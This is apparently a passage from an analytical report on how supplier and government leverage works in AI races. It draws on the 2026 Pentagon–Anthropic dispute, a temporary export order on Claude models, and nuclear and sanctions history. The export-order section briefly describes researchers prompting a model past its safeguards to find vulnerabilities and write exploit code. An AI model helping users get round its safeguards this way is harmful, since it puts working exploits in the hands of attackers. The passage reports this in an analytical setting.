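O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, quote the Pentagon as replying that it wouldn't let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting a critical tool. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter important technology creates a risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything. The Pentagon objected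 to the power its dependence gave Anthropic as a supplier.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the two exceptions. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and said that using them this way could endanger soldiers and civilians. It regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. As far as it knew, neither exception had affected a government mission.

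The government and Anthropic still disagree about how much Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, saying in November that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic has always described its exceptions as much narrower.

### From a ban on all business to a ban on defence work

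The Pentagon gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept its terms. When the company didn't, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that nobody who does business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) records.

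Hegseth's wording covered far more than the military's use of Claude. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the military, and Anthropic needs their data centres or chips. Amazon and Google also each owned at least 10% of Anthropic, according to its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). Applied as written, the ban would have required Amazon and Google to stop renting computing power to Anthropic, and Nvidia to stop selling it chips.

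Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this "a death blow" in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, thought Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and called the move "attempted corporate murder".

The formal designation in March was much narrower. The Pentagon made it under two procurement laws, known by their section numbers, 3252 and 4713.

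| | Hegseth's announcement | Formal designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | All the military's contractors, suppliers and partners | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| What they had to stop | All commercial activity with Anthropic | Using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work |
| Could Amazon rent Anthropic computing power? | No | Yes |

In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) said that section 3252 requires the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain. The law firm Willkie also thought the announcement went further than that law allows, but warned in *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) that officials could enforce it informally. A supplier that wanted more military contracts might drop Anthropic without being ordered to.

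Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. *Tech giants say Anthropic tools will remain available for nondefense work* (2026) quotes similar statements from Google and Amazon. The three companies were mostly referring to selling Claude through their platforms, but Google said more generally that it could still work with Anthropic on non-defence projects.

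Nvidia's view is harder to establish because it didn't respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment after Hegseth's announcement. But its chips remained available to Anthropic through other companies, including SpaceX. SpaceX launches satellites for the military, so Hegseth's original wording would have forbidden its data-centre deal with Anthropic.

### Two laws and two results

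Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under section 3252. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other while it considered the case.

The D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. The war with Iran had begun within hours of Hegseth's announcement. After these rulings, Anthropic could still work with other federal agencies but not with the Pentagon.

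On 27 August, Lin struck down the section 3252 designation. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it didn't cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, she pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company, which it would probably not have done if it feared sabotage.

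The administration was divided by then. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, reports that the Pentagon stood by the blacklist in early September after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the judges' concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". The judges rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions.

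Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage. She also thought the ruling would let the Pentagon make a contractor accept its demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

The ruling could also weaken suppliers that have nothing to do with AI models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by threatening to cut off the government over unpaid bills. If so, a supplier could endanger its military business just by threatening to refuse the government.

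On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not announced a decision by late November. The ban on using Claude in Pentagon work therefore remains in force, but Anthropic's suppliers can still do business with the company.

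### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The second episode began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was limited to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to find software weaknesses so that they could fix them.

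On 12 June, the government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to deny access to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone.

*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could get around the safeguards. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

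Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. In Anthropic's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The order didn't cover any of these models, so a foreign user who lost access to Fable 5 could try the same thing with GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 or an older Claude model.

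If Anthropic's tests were right, the order did almost nothing to stop the behaviour in Amazon's report. This is the clearest support in either episode for the claim that near-equals make a restriction pointless. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, and the government may have feared something worse than that one example. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model. Since Fable 5 shares Mythos 5's underlying model, someone who broke through all of Fable 5's safeguards might have gained abilities that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 lacked.

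The government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, at the cost of blocking more harmless requests. It also promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards
- tell officials promptly about serious ways around those safeguards
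- share reports on misuse with the government before publishing them
- provide staff and computing power for joint research

Some of these promises extended work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years, so it is hard to say how much the company gave up.

The order restricted the use of a product, not physical supply. Anthropic kept its chips and data centres and could continue training other models. But it lost 19 days of sales of its best general model, a long time when a model typically leads for about seven weeks.

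### Did near-equals make it easier to refuse Anthropic?

The Pentagon could more easily refuse to buy from Anthropic if another company sold something similar. On 19 February, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were already available on the military's unclassified systems. Their developers had lifted their ordinary safeguards for this use, and talks about classified systems had become more urgent.

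OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of Hegseth's post. Lockheed Martin agreed to stop using Claude and expected "minimal impacts", because it didn't depend on any single provider of language models. If Anthropic had been three years ahead of its competitors, the Pentagon and its contractors would have had to replace Claude with much worse AI.

Claude was the only model on classified systems at the time, and a senior official admitted that replacing it would be massively disruptive. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sensors for troops. The American military also used Anthropic's technology in the strikes on Iran that began just after the announcement, according to Duffy's *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*.

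Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. Anthropic offered to keep supplying it during the transition at a nominal price, which made it easier for the Pentagon to stop using it. When an interviewer asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses. His answer left open whether the Pentagon still used Claude for other work.

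A rival's model can therefore be nearly as capable as Claude and still take months to replace it, because somebody has to approve the new model for classified networks and connect it to existing systems. Test scores don't measure this delay. For the Pentagon in February, Anthropic's practical lead was closer to the six months Trump allowed than to the few weeks that separated the best models.

The Pentagon's threats also suggest that it wasn't sure it could do without Claude. *Anthropic and the DoW* describes how, before the deadline, the Pentagon had considered using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Compelling Anthropic made sense only if the Pentagon couldn't replace Claude, whereas blacklisting the company made sense if it could. Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal when Hegseth posted his announcement, according to Axios'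 *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026).

It is also unclear whether OpenAI, the substitute, gave the Pentagon the freedom it wanted. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound much like Anthropic's.

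But *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth Calls Claude a Security Risk* finds gaps in the version that OpenAI amended on 2 March. That version barred OpenAI's technology from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the permitted uses might change if the policy did. The Pentagon may therefore have found a supplier with looser limits.

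Responders in the bargaining experiments settled for less when they had a rival, but Anthropic refused to give in even though OpenAI, a near-equal, was ready to take its place. The whole contract was worth only about 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the start of 2026, and the company had plenty of other customers. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after the announcement. Anthropic also presented its two exceptions as matters of principle, so a larger contract might not have changed its answer.

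The blacklist cost Anthropic business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports a loss of billions of dollars, by the company's own estimate. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, though nobody knows how much more it would have raised without the blacklist.

In June, by contrast, Anthropic reached an agreement in less than three weeks. The export order affected all its customers, who could easily switch to OpenAI, whereas the formal blacklist affected only defence work. The terms were also easier to accept, since giving government testers early access took little time and didn't require Anthropic to give up either of its exceptions. Competition from near-equals probably made the company keener to settle, but so did its coming share sale, as Bove points out. The two episodes differ in too many ways to show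 which of these factors mattered most.

The government seems to have been more accommodating where Anthropic had no equal. In May, Michael called an earlier Mythos model "a separate national security moment" because it could find and fix software weaknesses, although his department was still trying to get rid of Claude. In June, the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again before it restored access to Fable 5. It may have done so because these users had no good substitute, or because it trusted a small group of American organisations more than the general public.

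### Did suppliers' stakes protect the company?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in Anthropic, and they earned money from the rent it paid them and from selling Claude to their own customers. Hegseth's version of the ban threatened all of this.

The suppliers' behaviour fits the idea that a supplier with a stake in a project is reluctant to cut it off, but it isn't strong evidence. The formal designation allowed them to keep supplying Anthropic, so they didn't have to defy the government to protect their investments. They also accepted the ban on using Claude in defence work. A supplier with no stake in Anthropic might have done the same, because it would have had a paying customer and no legal reason to refuse it.

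Amazon's stake in Anthropic may have given Amazon a reason to keep supplying the company. But it didn't prevent the June order, which followed a report by Amazon's own researchers that found fault with Anthropic's products.

Hegseth's original ban would have been a real test only if it had become binding, because each supplier would then have had to choose between Anthropic and the US military. Computing power was scarce, so Amazon and Google could probably have rented Anthropic's capacity to another customer, perhaps one of its near-equals, and lost little income from their data centres. They would have lost more on their Anthropic shares, which the ban might have forced them to sell at a very low price. They could have challenged the ban in court, but they might have obeyed it in the meantime, and Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power before any judge ruled.

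## Uranium control, nuclear exports and sanctions as historical evidence

GPT-4's lead of about a year is the longest any AI project has yet had, so evidence of how supply leverage works in a one-leader race has to come from other technologies. The atomic bomb is the closest case. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. During those four years, the United States tried to keep uranium away from other countries.

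Nuclear exports and economic sanctions provide many more cases of refusal, although most of the targets were followers or small countries rather than leaders.

### Buying up the world's uranium

In June 1944, the United States and Britain created the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, which can also be turned into bomb material. Its chairman, General Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) explains that he wanted to secure ore for his project and deny it to other countries, especially the Soviet Union. His staff searched tens of thousands of documents for deposits and compiled information on more than fifty countries. According to Wikipedia's *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, Groves put $37.5 million for the Trust into an account exempt from the usual audits.

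The most important ore came from the Belgian Congo. In September 1944, Belgium's foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, sent the American ambassador in London an agreement to supply about 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide. Belgium also gave the American and British governments first refusal on all Congolese uranium and thorium during that contract and for ten years afterwards. In return, they promised to help get the materials to reopen the mine and to give Belgium a share in any commercial use of the ore for energy.

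The seller, African Metals, had some bargaining power even though it had few other customers. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that the company insisted on a gold clause to protect the price if currencies lost value. American law didn't allow such a clause, so the United States paid a 15% premium on its share instead.

Groves told the same meeting that the Trust wanted exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. The Trust hoped to mine out the Congo's ore within ten years. It was also trying to gain control of Portugal's uranium, and British officials had stopped the mining of thorium-bearing sands in Travancore, India.

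The American lead also affected Britain, which had to wait for ore even though it was a partner in the Trust. Another State Department record shows that all the Trust's uranium went to the United States for weapons during the war, and that British members of the committee pointed out that this would leave their country with no reserve.

### Why the scarcity estimate failed

In a letter to the committee's chairman on 3 December 1945, Groves estimated how much of the world's uranium the Trust's member countries and their suppliers controlled.

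| Source of uranium | Share the Trust's group controlled | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Countries already producing it | 97% | Not stated |
| Large, lower-grade deposits that could soon be developed | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
| Large, low-grade deposits that might be usable in ten years or more if cost didn't matter | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

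Groves accepted that the Trust could never control everything. But he thought the Soviet Union probably couldn't use its own ore unless it completely disregarded the cost. The committee heard that such poor deposits would require a revolution in extraction methods.

Physics Today's *Soviet uranium boosters* says that when Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant uranium mining and hadn't found any promising deposits. It got some uranium from the United States during the war. In 1950, the House Committee on Un-American Activities heard that American officials had licensed exports of uranium materials to the Soviet Union, and discussed a reported shipment in 1943.

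After the war, the Soviet Union got most of its first uranium ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Geologists also found deposits in Central Asia, but these were so remote that mining them required years of construction. According to the Nuclear Museum, Soviet mines were producing enough ore for industrial-scale enrichment by 1948.

Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, adds that the Soviet Union was using deposits in the Urals by 1946. Its ore was often only 1% to 2% uranium, whereas the best ore available to the Americans was at least 50%. Getting the same amount of uranium from 1% ore as from 50% ore requires processing 50 times as much rock, which is very expensive, but Stalin was willing to pay for it. Groves had correctly identified the condition under which the Soviet Union could use its own ore, but assumed it wouldn't be met.

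As a result, American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb put the date too late. Groves expected it to take 20 years, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. CIA analysts were much closer, but on 24 August 1949 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb five days later.

The CIA had evidence that could have corrected its estimate. In early 1947, sources reported that a factory in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made only three to five tons a year. Such calcium can be used to make uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of metal a month. In a report that June, the CIA recognised that this pointed to two large reactors. But it believed that the Soviet Union had too little ore to supply them, and concluded that the programme must be going badly.

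Steury traces the mistake to the analysts' confidence in prewar geological surveys. They dismissed the calcium evidence because of their estimate of Soviet ore, when they could have used that evidence to check the estimate. They also judged Soviet progress by the pace of the American project, although Soviet scientists had help from spies and captured German experts and knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

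It is hard to know how much time the Trust gained. Soviet mining reached an adequate scale only about a year before the country's first test, so a shortage of ore may well have slowed the programme. With the best ore in the world, the Soviet Union might have tested a weapon in 1948 or even earlier, but it also had to build reactors and design the weapon.

Because the leader itself controlled the supply, the Trust isn't an example of suppliers restraining a leader. Belgium might have been able to restrain the United States by withholding Congolese ore, but it chose to sell. It was fighting on the same side and had few other buyers, so its position was weak, as the bargaining models predict for a supplier in a one-leader race.

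### When suppliers compete

By the 1950s, several countries could build nuclear equipment and wanted to export it. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), the political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that competition between them largely explains how nuclear weapons spread. A buyer with several possible suppliers can play them off against one another to get lower prices, better equipment and looser rules on its use.

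Great powers try to prevent this by organising suppliers into a cartel. The cartel's main task is to stop sales of plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium from used fuel, because a country needs one of these to make material for a bomb. Gheorghe expects a cartel to work best when there is only one great power, less well when there are two, and worst when there are several. Intense rivalry makes it harder to maintain. (She calls a world with one great power unipolar, but this has nothing to do with how many projects are racing.)

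To test her argument, Gheorghe identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants.

| Period | Great powers | Countries that acquired the bomb | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, in intense rivalry | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, in milder rivalry | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1 | 0.4 |

South Africa gave up its weapons in the last period, so the total number of nuclear-armed countries stayed the same. The pattern fits her argument, but ten countries are too few to prove it. The first seven include the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the bomb before there was much of an export market. The other five acquired it between 1950 and 1974, or two per decade.

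Her case studies are more informative because they follow the negotiations. India began with offers from both sides in the Cold War. In July 1955, while the Americans were arranging to provide a research reactor, the head of India's nuclear programme accepted an invitation to Moscow and then left the Americans unsure what the Soviets had offered. India also let Britain know that other governments were interested, and got a better reactor design from Britain than France had proposed. It refused international inspections of the facilities it imported. A Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology later helped India make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

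That test alarmed the United States and the Soviet Union, which started the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975. At the time, South Korea was trying to buy reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States persuaded France to withdraw in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold its reactors unless South Korea gave up the French plant. The United States also threatened to stop funding the reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

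Romania had more time to exploit the competition. It negotiated with at least six countries for power reactors, and Canada offered such generous terms that the head of its state nuclear company asked, "Are we that desperate?!" In 1978, Romania bought plutonium-extraction equipment from France, which charged less than an American company and required less stringent inspections. Romanian scientists extracted some plutonium in 1985. After the Cold War, Romania could no longer get the foreign help it needed to expand this work and settled for a civilian programme.

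Gheorghe's later book, *Market of Doom*, similarly compares China, India and Israel, which bought while suppliers were competing, with Brazil and Iraq, which came too late.

In *Article Review 136* (2020), the political scientist Bryan Early offers other explanations for the decline after 1974. The growing number of treaties and rules against nuclear weapons, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, could have caused it regardless of the number of great powers. Suppliers may also have learned from India's test which exports were dangerous, in which case they might never sell so freely again. Early notes that Gheorghe's prediction for a world with several great powers remains untested, and thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to find out whether it is right. Matthew Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2009) instead uses suppliers' strategic positions to explain why some help other countries with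 sensitive technology.

These objections weaken the claim about great powers more than the claim about competition. India and Romania got better terms by dealing with several suppliers. South Korea is harder to interpret because it depended on American protection and money as well as nuclear imports. It might have given in even if France had been willing to sell.

India gained from having several sellers, whereas near-equal AI projects are rival buyers. A project that needs TSMC can't choose among sellers as India could, though it might be able to make the three memory makers compete for its business.

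The Nuclear Suppliers Group also shows that rivals can agree to restrict supply to others. Through it, the United States and the Soviet Union, enemies with roughly equal power, worked together to deny bomb-making technology to other countries while keeping their own weapons. Two near-equal AI projects, or their governments, might support a ban on selling chips to newcomers long before either would accept a limit on its own supply.

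### What sanctions data can show

There are far more recorded cases of economic sanctions than of nuclear programmes. The 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It gives each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. By this measure, about a third succeeded.

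Both scores require judgment, especially when a government also used force. In 1997, the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that in many of the others, military force had decided the outcome or the target hadn't really given in.

A larger dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions, has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes threats that nobody carried out, which matters because the most effective threats never lead to sanctions. Suppose governments threaten 100 countries and 40 give in. The governments impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those give in. Counting only the sanctions gives a success rate of 25%, but counting all the threats gives 55%.

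AI cut-offs have the same selection problem. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company defied a deadline. If another project accepted a supplier's terms to avoid losing its chips, there would be no cut-off to study and perhaps no public record of a threat. The visible cases could therefore make supply leverage look weaker than it is. But suppliers probably avoid threats they expect to fail, so the success rate of the threats they do make could overstate that leverage.

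Joint sanctions should hurt more than those from a single country, because the target has fewer alternative trading partners. But earlier studies tended to find that countries acting alone succeeded more often. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan tested this again in 2009 with newer data on threats and sanctions, and found the opposite. The disagreement may partly reflect how governments choose their cases, since they have more reason to form a coalition against a target that is hard to coerce. Coalition members can also have different demands, so the target may be able to satisfy one member and leave the others with a weaker embargo.

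Third countries can undo a refusal to supply by taking over the trade. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), Early found that when the United States imposed sanctions, some countries gave the target aid for political reasons, while others, often American allies, profited from the extra trade. An ally has companies that can replace American ones, and Washington is reluctant to punish it. Chips reached China through South-East Asia in a similar way, although traders there can only resell chips made by others.

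Sanctions research measures whether a government changed its policy, so it is most useful for judging whether a supplier could win concessions from a project. It is much less useful for estimating how long a refusal to supply delays a technology. A project could reject every demand and fall a year behind as a result, yet the case would still be counted as a failed sanction.

### Ore and chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. Several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium or plutonium, because both are physical inputs that a government can try to control. Critics reply that AI has uses throughout the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and comes largely from private companies. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be useful, since we may learn something from why a policy that worked for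 nuclear weapons doesn't suit AI.

The biggest difference between uranium ore and chips is that ore already exists in the ground. The Soviet Union had to find it, mine it and accept a low grade. Advanced chips come from a long chain of specialised firms, and Huawei's small output suggests that a country with money and territory still can't replace that chain quickly.

But experts in 1945 made a similar argument about Soviet industry. War on the Rocks describes a Union Carbide executive's testimony about the Oak Ridge plant, which separated the useful form of uranium with over five million extremely delicate barriers. He thought the Soviet Union would need five years just to develop the barrier and at least ten to build such a plant. In 1948, Groves was still writing that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and skilled people to come close to the American achievement. The Soviet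 Union tested a bomb the next year. Producing plutonium in reactors gave it another route to a weapon, so it didn't have to reproduce every American plant first.

A project cut off from the best chips might also find another route, such as by using more of the weaker ones or improving its software. Today's chip industry is more specialised than anything in 1945, so estimates of ten years are more believable now, but they deserve the same suspicion if they assume the other side will copy each step.

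When frontier AI projects are nearly equal, a chip shortage is worse than an ore shortage in one respect. Groves assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. Once a country had enough material for a bomb, it could threaten its enemies even if they had many more bombs. A frontier AI project has no comparable threshold, because its rivals keep adding computing power.

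The Soviet Union could also disregard costs because it was a state whose leader considered the bomb essential. A company that had to pay 50 times as much for computing power would go bankrupt unless a government covered the cost. Private projects are therefore easier to stop than the Soviet programme was, as long as no government considers them essential.

Intelligence analysts could repeat the Bitterfeld mistake with chips. Suppose they are confident that a project has too little computing power to build a frontier model, and it releases one anyway. They might assume it copied a rival or exaggerated its test scores, and either could be true. But the project might also have obtained more chips, so its electricity use or imports of cooling equipment would be worth checking before anyone trusted the original estimate.

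A leading AI project could try to imitate the Trust by buying up supplies before its rivals do. A project three years ahead would probably have more money for long contracts than anyone else, and could use them to keep its rivals short of chips. Suppliers might prefer to save some capacity for those rivals, but they couldn't if they had promised the leader first refusal, as Belgium did.
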